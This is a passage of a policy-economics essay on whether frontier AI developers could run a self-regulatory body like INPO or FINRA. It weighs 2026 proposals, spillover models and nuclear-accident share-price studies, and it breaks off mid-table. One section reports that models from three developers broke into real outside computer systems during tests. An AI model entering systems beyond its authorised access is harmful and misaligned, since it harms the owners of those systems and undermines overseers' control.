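A body that prevents accidents doesn't undermine itself the way a programme that only reassures people does. It makes accidents less likely but leaves s unchanged, so each firm still has as much to lose from a rival's lapse. Managers may grow complacent after a long quiet spell, but they would be misjudging the risk, whereas managers under a reassurance programme would be correct to calculate that they should drop the precaution.

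Spillovers stayed low while Responsible Care existed, so a firm that understood this would expect them to return if the programme collapsed. Lenox's evidence on why firms stayed suggests that some did understand it. But this gives members a stronger reason to keep the programme looking healthy than to keep it strict. The programme may also fail to reassure investors after a major disaster, when firms need it most. Investors who overlook a fire that injures four workers might still react to another Bhopal, and the share-price data include no accident on that scale.

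King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a public regulator or an independent certifier, who know enough to judge a firm and have no stake in its success. The later results on certification suggest that an informed outsider isn't enough without a serious penalty. In the five-firm example, an outsider that could impose an expected penalty of more than $0.2bn would keep every firm compliant whether the spillover was $5bn or zero.

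## Three views on whether AI developers meet the conditions

Whether AI developers could police each other became a practical question in 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body for their own industry. Most of the year's proposals copied FINRA, the supervised self-regulatory organization for brokers, rather than INPO. FINRA doesn't depend on shared fate, because brokerages have to join it to trade securities, whether or not they care what happens to each other.

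### The plans and what became of them

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, made one of the first detailed proposals in April. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) called for Congress to make every large developer join a self-regulatory organization (SRO) under a new federal agency. The Frontier Model Forum would become the SRO and would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems acting on their own. It could require developers to test models for a minimum period before release, or to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. A developer that released it anyway could face a fine and the suspension of the model. In extreme cases, the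 SRO could bar a company from operating.

In June, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". Google also wanted the rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

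That month the companies also saw how the government might control them if they didn't police themselves. The Commerce Department used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

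Hassabis published his own plan on 14 July. Developers would pay for a body that tests frontier models for dangerous biological and hacking abilities and for deception. At first they would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Most board members would be independent. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year.

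Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with input from industry (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise the new body, as it does FINRA.

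The plan then lost its federal part when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by The Information that they hoped to launch the Standards Authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce anything, and by early December they did not appear to have launched it.

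The White House took a different approach, and at the end of September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

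On 3 December the task force and the companies set their first deadlines. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance. Semafor calls the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord also involves no peer inspection, since each company answers to its own auditor and board.

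As of December 2026, the industry body closest to existing has three founders, no supervisor and voluntary membership. Thomas wanted membership to be compulsory from the start, and Hassabis wanted it to become compulsory eventually.

### Developers as hostages of each other

Trout makes the fullest argument that developers have good reason to build their own INPO. He first sets aside ordinary product failures, which he doesn't think require an industry body. When a chatbot invents facts, annoyed users can switch to a better one, so competition already pushes developers to fix the problem.

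Catastrophes are different because customers can't easily reward a developer for avoiding something that has never happened, and because the damage would spread beyond the company responsible. Trout's precedent is nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. He expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to have similar effects, since it would be a rare and heavily publicised disaster in an industry that much of the public already distrusts. In the extreme case, one developer's carelessness could cause the whole industry to collapse into a new "AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest.

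If that is right, a developer that cares only about profit still has a reason to want its rivals inspected. It also has a reason to free ride, as firms in any commons do, and Trout expects the temptation to be strong because the industry is so competitive. But the companies would all want the same thing, and their disagreement would be about how to enforce it.

Trout has another argument that doesn't assume selfishness. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning people can each take a risky action alone, and the one who most underestimates the danger goes ahead. Suppose a dangerous model looks safe to any given developer with probability p, and that n developers judge independently. The chance that at least one of them releases such a model is

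1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, the chance is 5% with one developer, about 23% with five and about 40% with ten. Real developers share methods and read each other's research, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figures would rise more slowly. Still, even idealistic developers would do better if they compared their judgments before acting. The formula also complicates the condition on numbers. A body with more members is harder for any one company to dominate, but having more developers also raises the chance that one of them makes the fatal mistake.

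The utilities founded INPO only after a reactor had melted down. Trout sees no reason why AI developers can't act before a disaster, and a supporter of his argument could cite the Standards Authority as a sign that they are doing so. Three of the industry's fiercest rivals kept working on a common body after the government's version stalled. Even if they are trying to head off harsher regulation, that would fit the theory, because a law that applies to every developer is one way they share a fate.

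Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, offers a less flattering explanation. He accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to a few dominant companies writing them. Both Gomez, as a smaller competitor, and the companies he accuses have an obvious interest in who writes the rules.

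Trout doubts that the shared threat will be enough to make developers police each other. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum "has a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. The obstacles he lists include distrust between competitors, antitrust law and the companies' different ideas about the risks. His article gives strong reasons to think developers have a motive to police each other, but much weaker reasons to think they will do it without outside help.

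### Few, fast and racing

Sceptics can accept everything Trout says about a disaster and still reject the comparison with nuclear power. They would say that the utilities were numerous, barely competed and ran reactors that changed slowly, while frontier developers are few, compete hard and release new systems every few months. No single critic of the 2026 plans makes this full argument, and some of its strongest points come from people who want an industry body.

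Much of the argument about the race comes from Trout. Many developers are start-ups that lose money heavily and must keep growing to keep their investors. Their managers are probably most aware of the danger of falling behind a competitor, since a catastrophe is rare, uncertain and perhaps years away. Trout also expects the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest to be the one that most underestimates the risk, which makes the leader of the race unlikely to restrain itself.

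Thomas writes more bluntly that competition "is preventing" AI safety. His main example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He adds that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. In winner-take-all competition, where whoever gets ahead expects most of the profit or power, a company may think it can't risk even a short delay.

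Thomas estimates that an AI SRO would have "perhaps, a dozen" members, each with outsized political and cultural influence, and accepts that so small a membership concentrates power. An SRO with three thousand brokers can risk offending one of them more easily than an AI SRO could risk offending Google, particularly if Google had helped to found and fund it.

The remaining difficulty is how quickly AI changes. Thomas points out that rules written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, the next generation of OpenAI's models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, go further and argue that nobody yet has a settled science for assessing frontier systems. Models quickly outgrow the tests, and a certificate may be of little use once the system has changed. All three have worked on technology policy, two of them as senior AI officials at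 federal agencies, so their objection doesn't come from a dislike of regulation. They don't think the problem rules out such a body, but they would have it certify a developer's processes, monitor its systems continuously, and admit that early results are provisional.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research organisation LawZero, objected to the voluntary start of Hassabis's plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that he understood the pragmatic case for it but insisted on "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system and wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Bengio did not reject an industry body, and Kahn doesn't report him discussing spillovers or the number of firms. But his objection fits the sceptics' case better than most, because a voluntary scheme depends entirely on the companies' own motives. If the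 race motivates them more than the shared threat does, they will leave or ignore the scheme once it conflicts with their interests.

### Critics with other reasons

Much of the published criticism of the FINRA model concerns conflicts of interest and barely addresses shared fate. Kahn cites several examples. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. SLCG, a consultancy that advises on securities lawsuits, found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label for high-risk firms in the first year it could, although at least 13 brokerages seemed to deserve it. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thinks self-regulation of AI would necessarily create conflicts of interest.

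Nguyen and colleagues make a similar objection alongside their point about pace. They compare a body that developers pay for to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They propose keeping AI companies' money entirely out of defining what "safe" means and having the companies pay for shared testing equipment instead.

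These worries are serious, but they don't show that AI differs from nuclear power, because INPO has the same conflict of interest and still gave Peach Bottom its worst grade. The objections about number, pace and the race are more specific, and they would apply to an AI body even if everyone who worked for it were honest.

Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. Low fines may be a sign of capture, and they also do too little to deter free riding. The savings from shirking could be far larger for an AI developer that gets to market first.

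Other critics care mainly about who should hold public power. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would give SROs a narrow role under public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, distrusts a regulator that the White House controls and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. Meeting the shared-fate conditions wouldn't resolve these critics' concerns, because a conflict of interest or an abuse of power could ruin an AI body even in an industry that met them all.

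### Creating the conditions by law

Thomas agrees with the sceptics that developers won't restrain themselves voluntarily, but he draws the opposite conclusion about an industry body. He thinks the problem is that careful developers fall behind careless ones. If the law makes every developer follow the same rules, caution no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage, and the companies don't need a shared threat to make them comply. He points to FINRA's brokers, who compete fiercely but follow common rules because they can't trade otherwise. A statute would also let developers coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

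The invented five-firm industry used earlier can show why this might work. There, a precaution saved a firm an expected $0.2bn if it acted alone and $0.6bn if all five firms complied. Suppose the precaution is a month of extra testing, which costs a developer $0.3bn in staff and computing, plus another $0.5bn in lost business if its rivals release while it tests. A developer that tests alone then pays $0.8bn to save an expected $0.2bn. If a rule makes every developer test, none loses business to the others, and each pays $0.3bn to save an expected $0.6bn.

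The rule needs strong enforcement, though. A developer that secretly skipped the test would save its cost and also take customers from four slower rivals. So the race makes a binding rule more valuable to the companies but also more tempting to break. The calculation also fails if customers can switch to a competitor that the rules don't bind.

Thomas answers the sceptics' other points. He thinks a small membership is easier to watch, and notes that Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. In April he proposed a board seat for every member. By July his design had the members elect the industry's representatives, with independent governors outnumbering those representatives by two or three. If the SRO was slow to write a rule, its government supervisor could set a deadline and then impose its own. He also expects developers to want enforcement against each other, because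 any given rule will burden some of them less than their rivals.

He seems to have given up some speed. In April he said that minor changes could take effect at once, and the agency would then have time to suspend them. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve all new rules, because the constitution doesn't let private bodies bind companies without government approval. The Cato Institute sees this as a general problem, because the more coercive power a private body has, the more closely the government must supervise it, and the slower and less private it becomes. In the 1930s the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission compared the agency's power to a shotgun kept "behind the door". Congress greatly expanded that power in 1975. The think tank would split the work among several specialised bodies. A federal agency would either make any decision to block a model or promptly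 review it.

Trout would instead tie the companies together through liability and insurance. He proposes that the government require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a mutual. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters and have a vote on the mutual's board, giving it a reason to watch its rivals and a way to influence them. The mutual would in effect become the industry's self-regulatory body. Thomas's approach mainly removes the disadvantage of being careful, while Trout's creates a spillover by making a rival's carelessness more expensive for the other developers, even if public opinion would not create one.

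Thomas doubts that insurance can do this without a regulator behind it. He points out that private insurers cover each nuclear plant for only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that insurers struggled for decades to reduce their clients' cybersecurity risks. He thinks companies that share liability for each other's disasters end up recreating a self-regulatory organization through private bargains the public can't see.

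Both schemes need the government to compel somebody. Thomas suggests starting with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president bring companies together for national defence, and making government purchases conditional on compliance. He still considers legislation essential. The planned Standards Authority has neither compulsory membership nor a supervisor, so we would learn little about Thomas's proposal if the Authority failed. Its success would be good evidence that a shared threat can be enough.

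### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four points, one of which is **spillover**, the harm that one developer's accident does to the others. Trout's comparison with Three Mile Island holds only if that harm would be severe, and it fails if customers would just move to a rival. Thomas's argument depends on spillover the least, because his rules would bind even a developer that had nothing to fear from another's accident.

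Everyone agrees that the number of developers matters, but they disagree about whether having only a few helps. Sceptics expect each member of a small group to be too powerful to discipline, whereas Thomas expects a small group to be easier to supervise. They also disagree about whether an industry body can write rules that stay useful given how fast the systems under test change. Compulsory membership doesn't solve that problem, because a law can also force developers to follow outdated rules.

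The last point is the **strength of the race**. The hostages argument works only if developers fear a shared disaster more than losing ground to competitors, and Anthropic's decision to drop its guarantee suggests that at least one of them didn't. Thomas thinks binding rules can remove the disadvantage of being cautious, but only if they also apply to the competitors who would gain most by ignoring them.

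## Does an accident at one AI developer harm the others?

AI has not yet had a disaster that could show how much one developer's accident would hurt the others, but accidents in other industries show fairly well when rivals suffer and when they profit.

Harm can reach a rival in four ways. Customers may give up on the whole technology, although they may also just change supplier. Investors and lenders may demand better terms from every company in the industry. Regulators may restrict all of them. And the accident may directly damage a rival's property, for instance if malicious software spreads from one company's computers to another's. A rival's total loss, s in the earlier model, is then

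s = I + R + P − G,

where I is the extra cost of raising money, R the cost of new restrictions, P the direct damage and G the profit from customers it gains. If customers abandon the technology altogether, G is negative.

When a rival's share price falls, investors are mostly forecasting what customers and regulators will do. The fall therefore estimates the whole of s, not just I, so adding the other parts of s to it would count the same loss twice.

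In the invented five-firm industry, joint enforcement was worthwhile only if s, the net loss to each rival from an incident, was above $2.5bn. If a minor incident costs each rival $0.2bn in higher financing costs and $0.3bn in new rules, but brings it $1bn of profit from the offender's customers, then s is −$0.5bn and the rivals are better off. If a disaster instead costs each rival $2bn in financing and $6bn in restrictions, and still brings it $1bn of profit from new customers, then s is $7bn. The five firms therefore have good reason to police each other against disasters but not against minor incidents.

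### When a rival's trouble is good news

*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) measured how the share prices of a company's competitors changed when it announced bankruptcy. The competitors lost 1% of their value on average. A bankruptcy suggests that something may be wrong with the whole industry, but it also leaves customers for the survivors to pick up.

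Competitors lost more in industries with a lot of debt, and in those where their shares had tended to move with the bankrupt company's. In highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors gained. *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide from EventStudyTools, which makes software for such studies, puts the gain at about 2.2%.

This is a problem for Trout because frontier AI is highly concentrated. But the result also requires low debt, so it may not apply if developers and the companies that build their data centres borrow heavily. Bankruptcies also differ from accidents, because a bankrupt company may close and leave all its customers looking for a new supplier, while a developer that survives an accident will keep many of them. *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023) collects earlier estimates showing that a company's own shares typically fell by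 more than 20% in a bankruptcy, but by about 1% or less after a product recall or data breach. Lang and Stulz therefore studied much bigger shocks than an ordinary product failure.

Cheng and McDonald (1996) found that when an airline went bankrupt, the surviving airlines' shares rose, but when a railroad did, the surviving railroads' shares fell. They attribute the difference to market structure. Part of the reason may be that passengers can easily book with another airline, while a factory often has only one railway line nearby. AI customers look more like the passengers, since many can easily switch to another company's model.

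But airlines don't always gain from each other's misfortunes. Trout points out that demand for air travel has dropped after fatal crashes and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Passengers learn nothing about whether flying is safe from a bankruptcy, but they might from a crash. For the same reason, an accident at one AI developer could help or harm its competitors. Customers who think the developer was careless can move to a competitor, but those who think the accident could have happened to any similar model would see no benefit in moving.

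Studies of data breaches and recalls broadly fit this explanation. After criminals stole customer data from the retailer Target in 2013, about 168 other retailers lost value, and those most like Target lost more, according to research summarised by EventStudyTools. Product recalls also hurt competitors on average, but competitors can gain when the hazard is severe or the recalling company is slow to deal with it. So a worse accident doesn't necessarily harm competitors more, because people may blame only the company responsible.

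Lenders seem to react much as shareholders do. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies pay significantly more for loans they take out or renegotiate in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy. The extra cost is smaller in concentrated industries, which is consistent with Lang and Stulz's result.

### What investors made of nuclear accidents

The shared-fate argument was first made about the owners of nuclear reactors, so the share prices of other reactor owners after Three Mile Island matter more to it than those of any retailer. In *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983) describe the accident's effects on the industry, including cancelled plants, tighter safety rules and delays in certifying new reactors, and then measure how investors reacted.

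*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents* (Aktar, 2005) reports that five weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, 83 utilities had lost 4% of their value on average. Those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear power had lost 6.6%. Utilities with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the Three Mile Island reactor, had lost 6.9%. The last two groups overlap, but the small gap between them suggests that investors worried more about nuclear power in general than about one manufacturer's design.

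Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, found by contrast that the accident appeared to have a negligible effect on other utilities. They followed 17 utilities that ran reactors and 28 with no nuclear investment from 60 weeks before the accident to 60 weeks after it. The plant's owner cut its dividend and told shareholders that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped with the costs, but the other utilities' returns fluctuated around zero.

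Their test was probably not sensitive enough to detect a loss of the size that Bowen and colleagues reported. By their figures, the nuclear group's weekly returns after the accident had a standard deviation of about 2%, after removing the effect of general market movements. Over 60 weeks, random movements of that size add up to a standard deviation of about √60 × 2%, or 15%, so a single loss of 6.6% could easily go undetected. The five-week result is more informative, although a shorter period is also more likely to capture a temporary panic among investors.

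*Investor perceptions of nuclear power* offers further evidence that the loss was real. It identifies three events between 1978 and 1982 at which nuclear utilities lost value relative to other utilities. One was the accident. Another came in the summer of 1980, when investors realised that cleaning up after such an accident could cost more than $1 billion and that insurance wouldn't cover all of it.

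Aktar repeated the analysis for the 1986 Chernobyl accident, using 99 American utilities. The Soviet reactor that exploded differed in design from almost every reactor in the United States, but the utilities still lost about 2% of their value, or more than $7 billion, in three days. The table shows how the loss varied after he adjusted for movements in the whole market.

| American utilities in 1986 | Change in share price |
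|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | −0.24% (not statistically significant) |
| Less than 20% nuclear | −1.59% |
| 20 to 40% nuclear | −1.91% |
| More than 40% nuclear | −2.64% |
| Building nuclear plants | −4.50% |
| Already in trouble with regulators | −5.59% |

Companies lost more the more they depended on the technology, which supports the idea of a shared fate. But the losses don't fit a pure reputation commons, because investors evidently could tell companies apart to some extent. Utilities that already had problems with regulators lost more than those on good terms with them. Those problems didn't always reflect careless operation, since some were disputes over who should pay for expensive new plants.

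Brewer and Jackson (2002), in *Inter-industry Contagion and the Competitive Effects of Financial Distress Announcements*, found that investors in finance also distinguished between firms. When large banks announced losses on commercial property in the late 1980s and early 1990s, life insurers' shares fell too. The size of the fall depended on where the insurer operated, what it owned and what investors expected regulators to do. This suggests that an AI developer with a good safety record would suffer less from a rival's accident than other developers would, and would have less reason to help police its rivals.

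Nuclear accidents have also harmed companies in other countries by prompting regulators there to act. After Fukushima, Chancellor Merkel announced a change in Germany's nuclear policy. A student thesis, *The financial impact of the Fukushima reactor meltdown on the stock returns*, estimates that shareholders in three German nuclear companies lost €6.94 billion, though none of the companies had any part in the accident.

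Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* uses the history of nuclear power to argue that one large AI disaster could stall the whole field. It cites an analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. The accident probably wasn't the only cause, because high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand were also making new reactors a poor investment.

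### The restrictions of June 2026

AI now has some evidence of its own about the regulatory channel. The Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026. Two weeks later, the government allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to a letter reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

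On the same day, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed that it would limit the launch of its new GPT-5.6 models, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining limits on Anthropic on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The government acted against one developer and, within two weeks, against another. A supporter of Trout's argument could reasonably see this as a small-scale version of what would follow a disaster.

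The problem with that reading is that Anthropic hadn't had an accident. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains that officials were afraid of how the models might help hackers. OpenAI was about to release a powerful new model, so the government had a reason to restrict it whatever Anthropic did. Two companies with similar products can face the same policy without either causing the other's trouble.

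The timing also counts against a spillover. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that an executive order from earlier in June had already created a licensing system in practice, although the order described its testing programme as voluntary. In early August, the administration reportedly finished a framework for all developers of "covered frontier models" but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this framework voluntary "in name only". Restrictions reached the whole industry within about two months, but the government had begun moving towards them before it took Fable off the market.

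Others thought the June action had little to do with safety. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* blames an almost year-long feud between the administration and Anthropic, which had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of its models. But that feud doesn't explain why the government then pressured OpenAI. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a pattern of interventions, without clear rules, in particular companies. If the government behaves this way, a developer may protect itself better by staying on good terms with officials than by inspecting its rivals.

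Competitors had a chance to gain, because for two weeks Anthropic couldn't sell its best models while OpenAI and Google could still sell theirs. Axios counts two interventions that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's, so Google seems to have avoided intervention. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could also help Chinese developers, whose models the American government can't withdraw in the same way.

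New rules can benefit some of the companies they bind. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups would find it much harder. If an accident led to such a process, R would be a large loss for a small developer but might be close to zero, or even a gain, for a large one. The companies best able to build an industry body might then have the least reason to fear the regulation that is supposed to motivate them to build it.

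Above all, the restrictions were short. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days, whereas Japan's reactor shutdown after Fukushima lasted several years. In June the American government showed that it can shut down a frontier model almost overnight, but not that it would keep a whole industry shut, which Trout's comparison depends on.

### Break-ins during tests

In the summer and early autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. These incidents were far from a disaster, but they are the closest the leading developers have come to a series of accidents.

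A customer alarmed by Anthropic's disclosure who thought of moving to Google would soon have learned that Google had a similar problem. That should have limited what any of the three companies could gain from the others' embarrassment. The similarity also made the incidents look like a weakness of the technology rather than of one careless company, and incidents of that kind tend to hurt rivals.

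The effect would be hard to measure with the methods researchers used on utilities. Anthropic was still privately owned, so it had no daily share price. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so even a large change in the prospects of their AI models might barely move their shares. Weekly sales would be a better measure, but a new model can change them more than any incident does.

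It is just as hard to tell from the timing whether the disclosures affected regulation. The administration finished its framework shortly after the first ones, but it had been working on one since June. A clean test would need an incident at one developer while little policy was being made, and rivals who could credibly say the same thing couldn't have happened to them.

The incidents do show why direct damage could matter more in AI than in nuclear power. A meltdown in Pennsylvania can't damage a reactor in Ohio, but a model that can break into one company's systems could also break into those of a rival developer or a cloud company that several developers depend on. That risk would give developers a reason to care about each other's security even if customers and regulators took no notice.

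### Does the public tell AI companies apart?

Public opinion turned against the whole nuclear power industry. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it, according to Just Security. Aktar cites polls in which people didn't regard Three Mile Island as a freak event and thought it could happen again. In an ABC News survey after Chernobyl, 58% of respondents said they were more afraid of a similar accident in the United States.

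AI starts from a worse position than nuclear power did, since most Americans are already more concerned than excited about it. Trout relies on such polling to predict that a disaster would set off a general backlash.

A poll question about AI in general can't show whether people would blame every developer for one developer's accident, because someone may dislike the technology and still trust one company more than another. A pollster would have to ask people how much they trust several named developers, before and after an incident at one of them. The developers would share a reputation if trust in all of them fell by a similar amount, but not if it fell for the one that had the incident and rose for the rest.

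An accident at one AI developer would probably harm the others, but less than an accident at one chemical or nuclear plant harms the rest of its industry. People who lived near chemical plants often couldn't tell the owners apart, and households don't usually choose which reactor supplies their electricity. With AI, people pick a product by name and may use it every day, so they can at least direct their anger at the right company. But users who can tell ChatGPT from Claude don't necessarily know which company tests its models more carefully, so if one of them helps cause a catastrophe, they have little basis for judging whether the other could do the same.

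The general public may also matter less than business customers, who can better tell a careful developer from a careless one because they can demand test results and have their own security staff question developers. After an accident, these customers could switch to another AI developer even while voters demanded restrictions on all AI.

### An industry too important to restrict

Governments may not be willing to punish AI developers as they punished nuclear utilities. Trout himself raises this possibility when he discusses "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to help it after a disaster. This requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry that seems too important to lose. He thinks the known threats already meet the first condition. He sees the second as increasingly likely, since administrations of both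 parties have come to treat AI as critical to national security and the economy.

The government could help without a bailout by paying to contain the damage, compensating the victims, or giving developers cheap loans and contracts so that the industry recovers faster. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon spill suggests that the companies responsible got little help of this kind, although they did rely on the government's emergency services.

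The invented five-firm industry can show how much this matters. Suppose that after a disaster each rival would pay $1bn more for finance but gain $2bn from the offender's customers. Industry-wide restrictions would cost it another $10bn, and the government would impose them with probability q. The expected spillover is then

s = $1bn + q × $10bn − $2bn,

which is above the $2.5bn threshold only if q is greater than 35%. If developers think the government will probably protect them, they have no reason to pay for an inspectorate.

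Protection also weakens a company's incentive to prevent its own accidents. If government aid cuts the company's loss from an accident from $10bn to $6bn, the precaution saves less in total, and joint enforcement pays only if s is above $3.5bn. For s to be that high, the government would have to be at least 45% likely to restrict everyone.

Trout observes that the two predictions partly conflict, because anyone who expects a regulatory backlash must think a bailout less likely. But both can happen, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis, when American banks got a rescue and much stricter laws.

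The events of June 2026 give some support to both sides. Axios reports that the administration had promised to keep out of the industry's way and was determined not to hold back American companies in their race with China. It still restricted two of the leading companies out of fear, before any disaster had happened. That makes it hard to believe that the government would do nothing after a catastrophe. But it also lifted the restrictions on both companies within weeks, and it could make the same argument about China after a disaster.

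After an accident, a government may be most likely to punish the company responsible and let the others keep operating, since it could then look tough without giving up the technology. This response would most weaken the argument that AI developers are hostages to each other's safety, because the careful developers would lose little and might gain the offender's customers. A government would find it harder to single out one company if the accident revealed a flaw that every model shared.

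### A disaster too large to learn from

The other objection concerns disasters so large that no industry would be left afterwards. In theory, these should give developers the strongest motive to take precautions, since no customers would move to a rival and no government would protect anyone. Suppose each of five developers is worth $500bn and one company's catastrophe would wipe out all five. A precaution that cuts a company's chance of causing it by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001 × $500bn = $0.5bn to the company acting alone. If all five take it, each avoids about $2.5bn in expected losses.

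But the developers would have to act on a danger that none of them had ever seen, whereas the utilities had a warning in Three Mile Island, which their industry survived. Trout notes that companies quickly learn to judge frequent risks but can't learn to judge rare catastrophes the same way. To act in advance, the developers would have to trust an estimate over their own experience.

Developers' experience may even mislead them. A developer that has gained some of a competitor's customers each time the competitor had a minor incident, over several incidents, will have learned that other companies' accidents are good for business.

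## Is a handful of developers too few?

AI developers may not be able to police each other, even if a disaster at one would badly hurt the others. There are only a handful of them, which could make an industry body much easier or much harder to run.

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each gets the benefit whether or not they contribute. In a small group, each member's share of the benefit is large, and one member may even gain enough to justify providing it alone. Members also notice when somebody stops contributing. In a group of thousands, one person's contribution makes no visible difference, so Olson expected large groups to do little unless someone compelled members to contribute or offered them something that outsiders couldn't have.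 FINRA fits this well, since the law requires brokers to join.

The contrary argument is that a small group, once organised, is harder to police. An enforcer with many members can offend or even expel one of them without losing much. It can also draw its inspectors from firms other than the one being inspected, as INPO does. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy supports a FINRA-style body for AI but worries that a few members could capture it. FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, and he expects an AI body to start with only a handful.

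Olson was mostly explaining why groups form, while the contrary argument is about whether they can discipline their members. Both can be right, because a small group may easily set up a body that can't punish anyone.

### What the number of firms changes

In the earlier model, every firm gains from enforcement if d(L + (n − 1)s) ≥ c. Let S stand for (n − 1)s, the total spillover that one accident imposes on all the rivals together. The condition becomes

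d(L + S) ≥ c,

and n has dropped out. In the invented five-firm industry, S was 4 × $5bn = $20bn, and each firm gained $0.2bn if all of them complied. If the same $20bn fell on 25 rivals instead of four, each firm would still gain $0.2bn. It would lose less from any one accident, but it would have more rivals who could cause one. A firm that shirks also saves the same $0.2bn as before.

This assumes that the total loss stays the same as the industry grows. If each additional rival also lost $5bn, a larger industry would have more reason to police itself. A fixed total seems closer to the situation in AI, where a public backlash would shrink a market whose size depends little on how many developers share it.

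With S fixed, the number of firms does change both the harm each rival suffers when one firm shirks, which is dS/(n − 1), and how much a body depends on any one member. The table uses the invented figures for the harm and assumes all members pay equal dues.

| Body | Members | One member's share of dues | Rise in the others' dues if it leaves | Expected harm to each rival if one firm shirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
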